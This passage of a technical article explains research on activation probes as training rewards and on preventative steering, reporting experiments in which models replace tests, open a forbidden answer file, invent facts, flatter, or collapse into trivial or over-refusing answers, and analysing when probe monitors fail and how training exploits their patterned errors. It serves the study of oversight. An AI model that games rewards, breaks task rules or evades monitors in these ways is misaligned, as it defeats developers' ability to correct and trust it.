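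The common alternatives take more compute. One is to sample many answers to the same prompt and use their average reward as the baseline. With 512 answers per update, sampling eight per prompt allows only 64 different prompts, compared with 256 at two per prompt. Choi and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of answers and an equally good baseline, using more prompts never makes the updates noisier. Another alternative is a critic, a second language model that predicts the value and is trained alongside the policy.

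They compared the methods on mathematics, code, science and other tasks with checkable answers. These are average scores over 17 benchmarks:

| Source of the baseline | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| Reward of one other answer (RLOO) | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| Average reward of eight answers (DAPO) | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| Separate critic (PPO) | 57.24 | 49.33 |
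| Linear probe (POISE) | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The gains over the other methods are modest, but POISE differs from RLOO only in its baseline, so that comparison isolates the baseline's effect. On Qwen3-4B, the estimated noise in the updates was also lower with POISE than with RLOO throughout training. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the researchers broke the rule by computing each answer's baseline from its own activations. The average score fell from 50.1 to 40.7, although this version also sampled one answer per prompt instead of two.

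In another test, Choi and colleagues trained critics only to predict values. Such a critic has the same architecture as a standard reward model, with a backbone and a single linear output. With 4,096 training examples for each method, the probe had a smaller average error than the critic in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. This fits the idea that small probes need fewer labels, but the probe may also have done better because it used activations from an answer, while the critic received only the prompt.

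The baseline leaves the goal exactly unchanged under the simple update above, but only approximately unchanged in POISE, which uses a common variant that limits how far each update can go. Even so, training does little to reinforce answers that fool this probe. A wrong prediction makes the updates noisier, but correct answers still receive a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If the developer added the prediction to the reward, the policy could get a higher reward by producing answers that the probe overrates.

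## What happens when a probe supplies the reward?

When a probe's score is part of the reward, training favours outputs that the probe scores well. Experiments with this set-up have had very different results. In one, cheating almost disappeared, while in another it became the dominant behaviour in most training runs.

### From a reading to an update

As in the flattery example, the policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the probe's scores raise or lower their rewards. The update then makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.

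Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A probe penalty of 0.5 on every response in the group would lower the average by 0.5 too, so the update would stay the same. The probe can therefore influence training only if its scores differ within the group, which they won't if the policy misbehaves in exactly the same way every time.

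### The two parts of the gradient

The gradient from Fel and colleagues has two parts because training can lower the average cost in two ways. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and let c(y) be the cost that the probe assigns to it. The average cost is

J = Σ π(y) c(y),

summed over all possible responses. If the probe reads the policy's own activations, both π(y) and c(y) depend on the policy's weights, so the product rule gives

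∇J = Σ c(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇c(y).

No one can list every possible response, so the developer needs averages over sampled responses instead. The second sum already is one, because it weights each response by its probability. The first becomes one with the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which follows from the derivative of a logarithm. The result is

∇J = average of [c(y) ∇log π(y)] + average of [∇c(y)].

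The first part changes which responses the policy writes. The second changes the cost of a fixed response, and it needs an attached score. Fel and colleagues' full version adds up a cost for each token and can give later tokens less weight.

The flattery example shows how different the two parts are. The flattering answer had a cost of 0.52 and the plainer one a cost of 0.12. Suppose the policy writes each half the time, and one weight, a, sets the log-odds of the flattering answer. The gradient of log π with respect to a is 0.5 for the flattering answer and −0.5 for the plainer one, so the first part is

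0.5 × 0.52 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 × (−0.5) = 0.10.

Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers a, and the flattering answer becomes rarer.

Suppose another weight, u, starts at 1 and multiplies every projection onto the flattery direction without affecting the wording. The gradient of the penalty with respect to u is 0.52 for the flattering answer and 0.12 for the plainer one, an average of 0.32. With an attached score, training would therefore lower u faster than it lowers a. At u = 0, the penalty would be zero however often the model flattered. A detached score gives u no gradient.

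Real networks have no weight as isolated as u, since most weights affect both the wording and the activations.

### Which model should the probe read?

If the probe reads the policy's own activations, the developer doesn't need another model, but the policy changes with every update. Wong, Engels and Nanda chose this option in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* because they consider it the most realistic for large training runs.

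Running the probe on a frozen copy of the policy's starting model takes extra computation, because the copy has to process every response again. In return, a given text always gets the same score, as it does from a standard reward model. The probe can detect that a response looks deceptive, but it can't detect anything in the policy's activations that leaves no trace in the wording.

The reader can also be an unrelated model, perhaps a larger one, with a probe of its own.

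During training, Prasad and colleagues scored responses by applying reward probes to the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Hosting that copy after training would have doubled the number of parameters, so they tried using the same probes on the trained policy's activations to choose among responses. The success rates hardly changed.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues wanted Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts in long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. They used four probes. One finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is made up. If that probability is high enough, the policy receives the claim again in a separate context and chooses whether to keep, retract or correct it. It then writes a short text to carry out that choice.

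The remaining two probes supply the reward. One scores retractions and the other scores corrections, because a good retraction only has to identify the mistake and admit uncertainty, while a good correction has to replace the mistake with something true. The researchers trained both probes to reproduce the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so an unreadable correction gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. The researchers also pushed the policy towards a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions, so that it wouldn't learn only the easier skill.

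After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer made-up claims than the original Gemma. This figure includes choosing the best of 32 candidate texts for each flagged claim. Out of every 100 made-up claims by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

- 10 disappeared because the trained policy invented less in its ordinary answers.
- 35 disappeared because the system placed corrections and retractions in the answer as the policy wrote it, and the rest of the answer then contained fewer inventions.
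- 13 were claims that the policy still made up but that its corrections and retractions resolved, after subtracting any new errors.

So 48 of the 58 percentage points depend on probes and corrections that run while the model is in use. A developer who deployed only the trained weights would get the 10% reduction. That reduction is a side effect, because the reward scored only how the policy handled flagged claims, not its original answers.

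The system still achieved a 31% reduction without placing corrections in the running text. The original Gemma did about as well with no training when the researchers gave it the monitoring probes and placed its corrections in the text. Training clearly improved the whole system, but the probes and in-text corrections account for much of the headline figure.

The trained policy made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. With corrections in the text, the average fell to 59.1, so a little of the 35-point effect may come from making fewer claims. Most benchmark scores stayed within a point of the original, although MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained policy's answer as the better one 50.9% of the time.

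One weakness is that the evaluation used the same grader, prompts and tools that produced the probes' training labels. If Gemini consistently mislabels some kind of claim, the probes could learn that mistake and the evaluation would score it as correct. The researchers checked samples by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

The probes were much cheaper than the grader. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward model would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps, while their reward computation cost about $3,800.

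### A forbidden answer file

In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, no other part of the reward favoured made-up facts. Fel and colleagues tested a harder case, in which cheating increases the task reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A file called target.txt holds the exact number, but the instructions forbid the model from opening it.

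A correct solution on attempt n earns

0.8 + 0.2/n,

which is 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second. Failure earns nothing. Opening the file is an easy way to get the full reward. There is also a permitted way, because the target is always the lowest number in the range and the policy can learn this from experience.

The researchers tried two kinds of direction. One was a logistic probe, which they fitted to activations at the points where the original model made permitted or forbidden tool calls. The other was a difference of means from synthetic software tasks with honest and cheating solutions. For each response they took the highest projection at any token and compared it with the rest of its group of 32:

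s = (response's highest projection − group average) / group standard deviation.

They then subtracted s times a multiplier of at most 0.4 from the reward. At that maximum, a response two standard deviations above average loses 0.8, and one half a standard deviation below average gains 0.2. The multiplier shrinks when the task rewards in a group are similar and reaches zero when they are equal. If the policy already peeked every time and always solved the puzzle on the first attempt, the penalty would vanish, so it has to take effect while some responses are still honest.

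Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A random direction made no difference. Every version of the probe reward, whether it used detached or attached scores on the policy's own activations or a frozen reader, suppressed opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98 by the end. Fel and colleagues averaged each version over three training runs.

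The honest-solving figure may partly reflect the pattern in the targets. That makes the results of a second test more informative. Without any further training, the researchers gave the same models chess puzzles, with the best move in another forbidden file:

| Training on Countdown | Peeking on chess | Honest solutions on chess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.01 |
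| Probe reward, policy as reader | at most 0.004 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Probe reward, frozen reader | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

When the original model didn't peek, it solved 26 of every 70 puzzles, or 37%, so less peeking alone doesn't explain the rise in honest solutions. The trained models also became better at solving the puzzles.

The frozen reader's lead on chess is harder to interpret. Fel and colleagues identify this reader as Qwen3.6-35B in their description of the set-up, but call it a frozen base model in their results. If it was the 35-billion-parameter model, the better score could come from its size as much as from freezing it.

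### When the probe score is the whole reward

Fel and colleagues also trained two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed, on harmful prompts. Unlike the Countdown policy, these models had no task reward, only a harmfulness score from a direction in the activations. The researchers penalised each token for the harmfulness scores that followed it, with less weight on distant ones, so that training could discourage the words that led into a harmful passage. A separate penalty kept both models close to a reference model.

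With a frozen reader, average harmfulness on a standard set of harmful requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on both models. The Mistral model also refused more harmless requests. On the safe prompts that the researchers used to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model), its answer rate fell from 98% to 80%, the lowest level they allowed. On safe prompts not used for that choice, it fell from 91% to 67%. The Llama model's rate fell less on those same unseen prompts, from 89% to 81%.

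An alternative method used a text-reading judge to build preference pairs. Mistral's harmfulness was 0.25 after this training, but the model still answered 91% of the unseen safe prompts. Which result is better depends on how much a developer minds unnecessary refusals. These experiments used one run per setting, so small differences mean little.

Longer training turned the answers into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were of little use. Freezing the reader couldn't prevent this, because the probe measured only harmfulness, not whether the answer was helpful.

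A probe reward also needs the unwanted behaviour to show up in individual responses. Fel and colleagues tried to stop OLMo 3 7B from becoming more sycophantic while it trained on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the answers, even though training on the whole set made the model more sycophantic. Adjusting the reward for individual answers gave roughly the same trade-off as lowering the learning rate. The model became less sycophantic only by learning less of everything else. Penalising the model's reliance on the sycophancy direction worked much better.

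### Three tasks where the probe wasn't enough

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with a flawed reward, and ran every condition ten times:

| Task | What the reward should encourage | How the model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Programs that pass the tests | Replacing the tests |
| Medical advice | Agreement with a doctor's answer | Agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion, for half the reward |
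| Short biographies | Detailed, accurate, well-written text | Inventing details, which count double |

Without a monitor, every coding run ended in reward hacking. In the biographies, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while the share of supported claims fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

The researchers trained attention probes on other datasets covering deception, sycophancy and hallucination, and applied them to the policy's own activations. A response that scored above the probe's threshold lost as many points as a fully correct answer would earn. With this first design, most coding runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model's real coding ability finished slightly below where it had started. The probe didn't reduce hacking at all on the other two tasks. A language-model judge used in place of the probe also gave little protection on coding.

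The probes weren't very accurate on these tasks. On coding responses, the probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of other responses. On medical advice, its AUROC was only 0.65, and at a strict threshold it caught 18% of the hacks.

### How much does a probe need to catch?

Wong and colleagues compare the average reward for hacking with the average reward for an honest attempt, and their comparison extends easily to other probes. Passing the tests earns 3 points, a program that compiles earns 0.5, and a flagged response loses 3. Suppose the probe catches a share r of hacks and wrongly flags a share f of honest attempts, and that honest attempts succeed with probability s. Then

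hacking earns 3.5 − 3r on average, and
an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

Hacking pays less than honesty when

r − f > 1 − s.

Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking rose sharply, so r − f had to exceed 0.65 for honesty to earn more than hacking. A monitor with 90% accuracy on both kinds of response has an r − f of 0.8, so hacking earns 0.8 and honesty 1.25. The coding probe's r − f was about 0.41, so hacking earned about 1.97 and honesty 1.26. Hacking would have earned more even if the probe's accuracy had stayed the same throughout training.

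This calculation is rough because reinforcement learning updates on sampled responses and doesn't compare the strategies' averages. But the inequality also explains why task difficulty matters. If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, r − f would need to exceed only 0.1.

Wong and colleagues directly tested the effect of problem difficulty. On their standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, all the unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On an easier set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, 60% of the runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference to the hacking rate, so the easier problems hadn't just delayed hacking.

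The calculation leaves out whether the probe's mistakes follow a pattern. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy has r − f = 0.4, almost the same as the probe's, yet it worked at least as well as the probe and the judge, even though both were at least as accurate as it was before training. Real monitors tend to make the same mistake on similar responses, and training can exploit that in a way it can't exploit random mistakes. Accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work as a reward.

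### Stronger penalties and dropped responses

A developer can compensate for a weak probe by increasing the penalty. If a flagged response loses k times the reward for a correct answer, the condition becomes

k(r − f) > 1 − s,

and the coding probe would meet it at k = 2. Wong and colleagues did find less hacking when the monitor contributed more to the reward, and light penalties failed completely. However, a strong penalty also made some runs collapse.

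The worst results came from a penalty proportional to the probe's score, set at twice the reward for a correct answer. This penalty lowers the reward for nearly every response, including honest ones, and can outweigh the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. In 40% of these runs, the model collapsed into giving trivial or meaningless responses that the probe scored low. Across the project, 12 of 670 runs collapsed, including two that the researchers attribute to a different change in the reward. A developer who tracked only the hacking rate would have counted the collapsed runs as successes.

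Another option is to remove flagged responses from the update without penalising them. Two separate experiments suggest that this isn't reliable, even though the policy never learns from a flagged response. When Fel and colleagues removed every peeking attempt on Countdown, they prevented the behaviour in only one of three runs. Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every coding hack, and hacking still took over in four of ten runs.

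In the coding experiment, even perfect labels missed some behaviour related to the hack. Some responses replaced the tests but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as hacks and training could reinforce them. Others tried to replace the tests and failed. Because the successful hacks were removed, the policy also never received a negative signal for them. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend combining removal with a monitor that flags generously, even though it will discard many honest responses.

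They applied these lessons to the other two tasks by lowering the threshold, using easier problems, and removing flagged responses instead of penalizing them. On medical advice, hacking fell by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmonitored training, to the level seen after training without the loophole, while performance fell by 1.2 points. The new threshold caught 75% of hacks instead of 18%, but it also flagged 48% of acceptable responses. On biographies, similar changes reduced hacking by only 9 points, and the easier problems and removal seemed to hurt slightly. The probe caught about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. A stronger language-model judge with a lower threshold cut hacking by 86 points on the same task, so the small reduction was due to the probe rather than to monitoring in general.

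### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Reader | Data for the probe | Does the task reward favour the unwanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, made-up claims | Frozen starting model | Same kind of task | No |
| Fel and colleagues, Countdown | Policy or frozen model | Same task, or synthetic software tasks | Yes |
| Fel and colleagues, harmful answers | Policy or frozen model | Harmful and safe answers from another dataset | No task reward |
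| Wong and colleagues, three tasks | Policy | Other datasets about a related behaviour | Yes |

Prasad and colleagues' success provides little evidence about whether a probe can suppress behaviour that the task rewards. Countdown and the coding task are the most comparable, since both reward cheating and use a probe to discourage it.

The choice of reader can't explain that difference on its own. Wong and colleagues read only the policy's activations, but Fel and colleagues also suppressed peeking when the policy was the reader, even with an attached score. A frozen reader might still have helped on the coding task, but nobody has tested that.

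The probe's accuracy is a better candidate. On Countdown, the logistic probe distinguished forbidden from permitted tool calls with 98% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) before training. Wong and colleagues also trained a more specific probe on responses from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack. It caught 92% of hacks in a separate test. When they repeated those three runs with the probe in place, hacking never took over, and the probe also suppressed it in new runs. But this experiment used somewhat easier problems, and to train such a probe, a developer would first need runs in which the model had already learned the hack. The synthetic software direction also worked on Countdown despite coming from different tasks, so closely matched training data isn't always necessary.

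Having an easy, honest way to earn the reward probably also matters. On Countdown, once the policy had learned where the target was, it could earn the full reward without peeking, and it eventually solved nearly every puzzle honestly. Qwen3-4B had no similarly easy way to solve medium and hard programming problems. The results on easier problems support this explanation. Removing the pattern from the Countdown targets and checking whether the probe reward still works would test it directly.

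The penalties also differ in form. Fel and colleagues compare each response with its group, so the most suspicious response loses reward relative to the others unless the multiplier is zero. A probe with a fixed threshold can miss every hack in a group and provide no signal. Wong and colleagues' score-proportional penalty avoids that problem, but it isn't relative to the group and doesn't shrink when the task rewards are similar. No experiment has tested the Countdown penalty on the coding task.

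The policies also differ in size, with 4 billion parameters for the coding task and 9 billion for Countdown, and neither study varied this. Chance is a less likely explanation, because all the versions of the Countdown reward worked, which would be unlikely if each failed as often as the coding probe did. Three runs of any single version are weak evidence, since a method that failed in 30% of runs would still succeed in all three about a third of the time.

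## What changes when steering is applied during training instead of at inference time?

A developer can make a trained model flatter less by subtracting a flattery vector from its activations whenever it runs. To prevent a model from learning to flatter, the developer usually adds the vector during training instead and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already produces flattery, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

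### Steering towards the trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 under the name preventative steering, in their work on "persona vectors". Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used it to keep Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from learning an "evil" persona. A language model first answers questions under prompts that ask for the trait and under prompts that ask for its opposite, and a judge model discards answers that don't fit. The persona vector v is the difference between Qwen's mean activations on the two sets of answers. The researchers then fine-tune Qwen on examples that show the trait. At every token they replace the activation h at layer 20 with

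h + εv,

where ε sets the strength. After training they leave out εv and test the model.

Suppose fitting the training examples requires a projection of 3 along the trait's direction, and the model's projection is 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to add the missing 2. If the developer instead adds a steering vector that supplies the 2 during training, the weights don't need to change, and the projection is still 1 after the developer removes the vector. If the developer subtracts 2 during training, the weights have to add 4, and the finished model has a projection of 5, which is higher than the 3 that ordinary training would produce.

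With ε = 2, Grant and colleagues cut the model's "evil" score (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 34.3 to 1.3 after training on moderately evil examples, and from 91.7 to 33.3 after training on extreme ones. A random vector of the same length barely lowered the score.

Subtracting the vector during training can be useful when the developer wants more of a trait. Samyani, Azarbal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, trained a model on maths solutions in Spanish, French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the finished model use much more Spanish. The same method failed when they trained another model on deliberately wrong trivia answers and subtracted an "evil" vector.

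Steering during training works only if the vector causes the trait, and a direction that detects the trait may not cause it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tests a candidate direction by steering the original model along it to see whether the model misbehaves more, then steering an already misaligned version the opposite way to see whether it misbehaves less.

### Removing the concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) removes a concept from the model's activations during training. The developer finds a unit vector v for a labelled concept and fine-tunes the model while replacing the activation h with h − (v · h)v, so later layers can't use that component. The developer deploys the model without the removal.

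The removal also affects the gradient. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited activation, the gradient with respect to the original activation is

g − (v · g)v,

which has no component along v. Training therefore gets no direct signal at that point to raise or lower the concept's projection.

This approach suits examples that a model can learn without the unwanted concept. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a dataset of code with hidden security flaws. Models trained on it often misbehave on unrelated questions too, which is called emergent misalignment. The paper suggests that the examples teach both a task, writing insecure code, and the persona of someone hiding malicious intent. A model could learn the task without the persona. But if the examples consist of flattery,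 a model can't fit them without flattering, and it would probably learn to do so through directions that the ablation missed.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to ablation because the developer has to know in advance which concept to label, and because removing the concept also removes any legitimate use the model made of it. Their alternative, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest pattern in the change to each weight matrix. It then discards that model and fine-tunes the original again, removing the same pattern from every gradient. The model keeps whatever its original weights contained along that pattern, but training can't add to it. On a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's performance on the task. However, GRASP relies on the strongest pattern being the unwanted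 one, so a developer should inspect that pattern before removing it.

### A formula for the trained policy

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, explain why steering, correcting the reward, prompting and filtering the data can all prevent a model from learning a concept. They begin with the usual objective of reinforcement learning, reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. For one prompt, it is

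Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)],

where r(y) is the reward for response y. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z gives a proper set of probabilities,

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. Training therefore multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

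If the reward is a sum of parts, such as one for correctness and one for flattery, the exponential is a product:

exp(r/β) = exp(r_correct/β) × exp(r_flattery/β).

To keep the model from learning flattery, the developer has to cancel the second factor.

### Two answers at even odds

Suppose a policy gives a flattering answer and a plain one equal probability. The flattering answer gets a reward of 1, purely because it flatters, and the plain one gets 0. With β = 1, training gives the flattering answer a weight of 0.5 × e ≈ 1.36 and the plain one 0.5, so the flattering answer's probability rises to 1.36/1.86, or 73%.

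The developer could subtract the flattery score from the reward. Both answers would then get a reward of 0, and the policy would stay at 50%. Filtering out the comparisons in which flattery explains the preference has the same effect, because it also removes the reward for flattery.

Steering leaves the reward unchanged. During training, the developer adds a vector that makes the policy choose the flattering answer 73% of the time. This is already the best policy under that reward, so training doesn't change the weights, and the rate returns to 50% after the developer removes the vector.

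Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction instead of a steering vector. The developer puts an instruction such as "Flatter the user" before each training example and leaves it out when the model is in use. If the instruction raises the probability of the flattering answer to 73%, the weights again don't need to change.

It is easier to see what happens at other steering strengths with log-odds, the logarithm of the flattering answer's probability divided by the plain one's. Even odds are 0, and 73% is 1. If steering adds s to the log-odds during training, the weights only have to supply 1 − s:

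| Log-odds added by steering | Log-odds learned by the weights | Flattering share after removing the steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% |

Steering too strongly therefore leaves the model less sycophantic than it was before training. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, saw a similar effect when they steered a model while training it on ordinary medical answers that didn't encourage any bad trait. Its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their normal levels to about zero.

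### What the formula assumes

The example assumes that the KL penalty compares the policy with the *unsteered* starting policy. If the developer also steers the reference policy, its log-odds of flattering start at 1. The reward adds another 1, so the best policy has log-odds of 2 and flatters 88% of the time. Steering supplies only 1 of that, so training has to build the other 1 into the weights. Once steering is removed, the finished model flatters 73% of the time, the same as if it had been trained without steering. Fine-tuning on fixed examples avoids this problem because the examples set the target.

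Bhalla and colleagues mostly use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The ordinary loss for a pair is −log σ(βΔ). Here Δ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, compared with the starting policy. To account for a concept, they change the loss to

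−log σ(βΔ + λA),

where A is how much steering favours the preferred answer over the rejected one in the unsteered starting policy's place, and λ is a weight. At the start of training Δ is 0. The pressure to prefer the chosen answer is 1 minus the value of σ, so it is 0.5 in ordinary DPO and 0.27 if λA is 1.

The formula also treats concepts as independent, which they often aren't. Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset that makes models overuse formatting. They tried to suppress one element at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables, but most methods also suppressed the others. A linear probe for one element tended to detect elaborate style in general. Using a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many narrower features, had fewer side effects but suppressed less formatting overall.

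### Planted traits and real ones

To test the four methods, Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B five traits: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and a habit of bringing up goblins. For each trait, they rewrote the responses to 5% of the prompts in an initial fine-tuning dataset to show the trait. For another 5% of prompts, they added pairs to the DPO data with a preferred answer that showed the trait and a rejected answer that was neutral. This taught the model all five traits. In the goblin experiment, it mentioned goblins in half of its responses to one set of test prompts.

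The researchers then repeated the training with each method, using a difference-of-means vector from separate examples to detect the trait or steer towards it. Reward correction, steering, inoculation prompting and filtering all reduced the traits substantially, but filtering was less reliable for broad traits. They filtered individual tokens, which works better for a habit that involves particular words, like mentioning goblins, than for a general tone like cheerfulness.

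These results support the formula, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers knew exactly which trait they had planted. The methods differed more on problems already in Dolci. DPO on this dataset made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Reward correction was the most consistent remedy across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement.

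The researchers first tried to strengthen refusal by steering towards it on the preferred answers, but the trained models became less responsive to the refusal vector. They got better results by steering towards refusal on the *rejected* answers. This fits the formula, because the data trained the models to avoid refusals, and the vector now accounted for part of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers suspect that steering at a particular layer gives a model an incentive to counteract the vector, whereas a corrected reward doesn't specify how the model should change.

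They also tried to prevent four narrower behaviours, including sycophancy about physics and invented links to sensitive resources. The best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. It seems much harder to separate a behaviour that occurs only with certain prompts from related concepts than to suppress a trait across all prompts.

### Do the weights really have nothing to learn?

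If a vector accounts for a trait in the training examples, adding it should make those examples easier to predict. Grant and colleagues tested this before training by measuring Qwen's average prediction loss on extremely evil answers. Without steering, the loss was 3.70. Inoculation prompts lowered it to 3.36, as expected, but adding the "evil" vector at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did.

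Weaker steering did lower the loss, which was lowest at ε = 0.75, but protection kept improving well past that strength. The "evil" score after training was 91.7 without steering, 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. Making the examples easier to predict therefore can't fully explain the protection.

The last row of the log-odds table also suggests that once the vector supplies more of the trait than the examples need, training has to push the activation the other way. Grant and colleagues measured the push along v as the cosine between v and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. It was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with steering, so steering reversed the push. Inoculation prompts only reduced it to 0.002.

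These are two views of the same thing. Because steering adds εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σ_t (gradient of L at token t) · v,

where L is the total loss. At first, increasing ε lowers the loss, which means that gradient descent would also move the activations along v. The loss reaches its minimum where the sum is zero. Beyond that strength the loss rises, and gradient descent pushes the activations back.

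This reversal may explain why preventative steering can also weaken a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues first made Qwen evil, then continued training it on extremely evil examples. Steering lowered its final evil score by 61.0 points relative to training without steering, while a set of three inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. A single fixed prompt works better than several, but in a milder version of the test it lowered the score by 4.8 points, compared with 28.2 for steering.

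The researchers also changed the push directly, without steering. Forcing it away from "evil" at every layer during one pass through the evil data reduced the final score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards "evil" on harmless data raised the score from 0 to 97.7, though such interventions can badly damage a model's coherence. Removing the push left the score almost unchanged, at 89.6. If this holds more generally, concept ablation can't work just by blocking the gradient along one direction, and probably also depends on keeping the concept from later layers.

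Steering strongly enough to protect a model from an unwanted trait can also limit what else it learns. When Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil examples in capital letters, the model trained without steering used capitals for 99.4% of its text on new questions. Preventative steering at ε = 2 reduced this to 50.8%, even though the vector was for evil, not capitals. Stronger steering gave nearly complete protection against the evil persona, but it also largely prevented the model from learning to use capitals.

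### A constant steering vector is a change to a bias

As mentioned earlier, adding a steering vector in an MLP layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias. To see why, suppose the MLP ends by multiplying some activations a by a matrix W and adding the bias b. If h is the residual stream before this step, the layer's output is h + Wa + b. Steering adds αv:

h + Wa + b + αv = h + Wa + (b + αv).

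An engineer can therefore store b + αv as the new bias and get the same outputs without any steering code. If the model has no such bias, the engineer can add one. This works only if the vector and its strength are the same for every token and every input, which rules out conditional steering.

In these terms, preventative steering shifts a bias by εv, trains the other weights, and then shifts the bias back. The last step subtracts the vector from the network that fitted the examples, just as inference-time steering does. The two methods seem to have opposite signs only because we compare the shift made before training in one with the shift made after training in the other.

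In the flattery example, the two methods give the same result. Ordinary training takes the log-odds to 1, and subtracting s at inference time leaves 1 − s, as in the table. It doesn't matter when the developer steers, because the model has only one thing to learn. But a real model can fit the same examples in many ways. Steering during training changes where the model starts, which partly determines the solution it finds.

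### Side effects

Chen and Arditi's experiment suggests that the starting point matters a lot. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, using 20 phrasings of each. For the model, a true but unfamiliar fact is much like an invented one, so they expected it to also learn a general tendency to make things up. Ordinary training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more.

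The researchers then chose the strength at which each kind of steering brought hallucination back to its original level. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 37% with inference-time steering and was 79% with preventative steering. Only inference-time steering reduced MMLU scores. Ordinary training may have linked the new facts to a tendency to hallucinate, so that subtracting the vector suppressed both. The comparison covers only one task on one small model, with steering at every layer, but it is unusually fair because hallucination was equal in both cases.

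Steering can change a model's other behaviour even when its MMLU score stays stable. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three steered models still refused harmful requests. As steering strength increased, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points, but refusals changed a great deal. With a hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% on a Llama model, and from 72% to 4% and 91% to 6% on two Qwen models. Hallucination fell much less and stayed at 70% or above.

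Tang and colleagues note that training on the hallucination data had itself damaged refusals, so steering may have partly undone that damage. Sycophancy vectors had smaller and less consistent effects. On the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark, but results improved slightly on another. Each result comes from a single run, but a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed all these changes.

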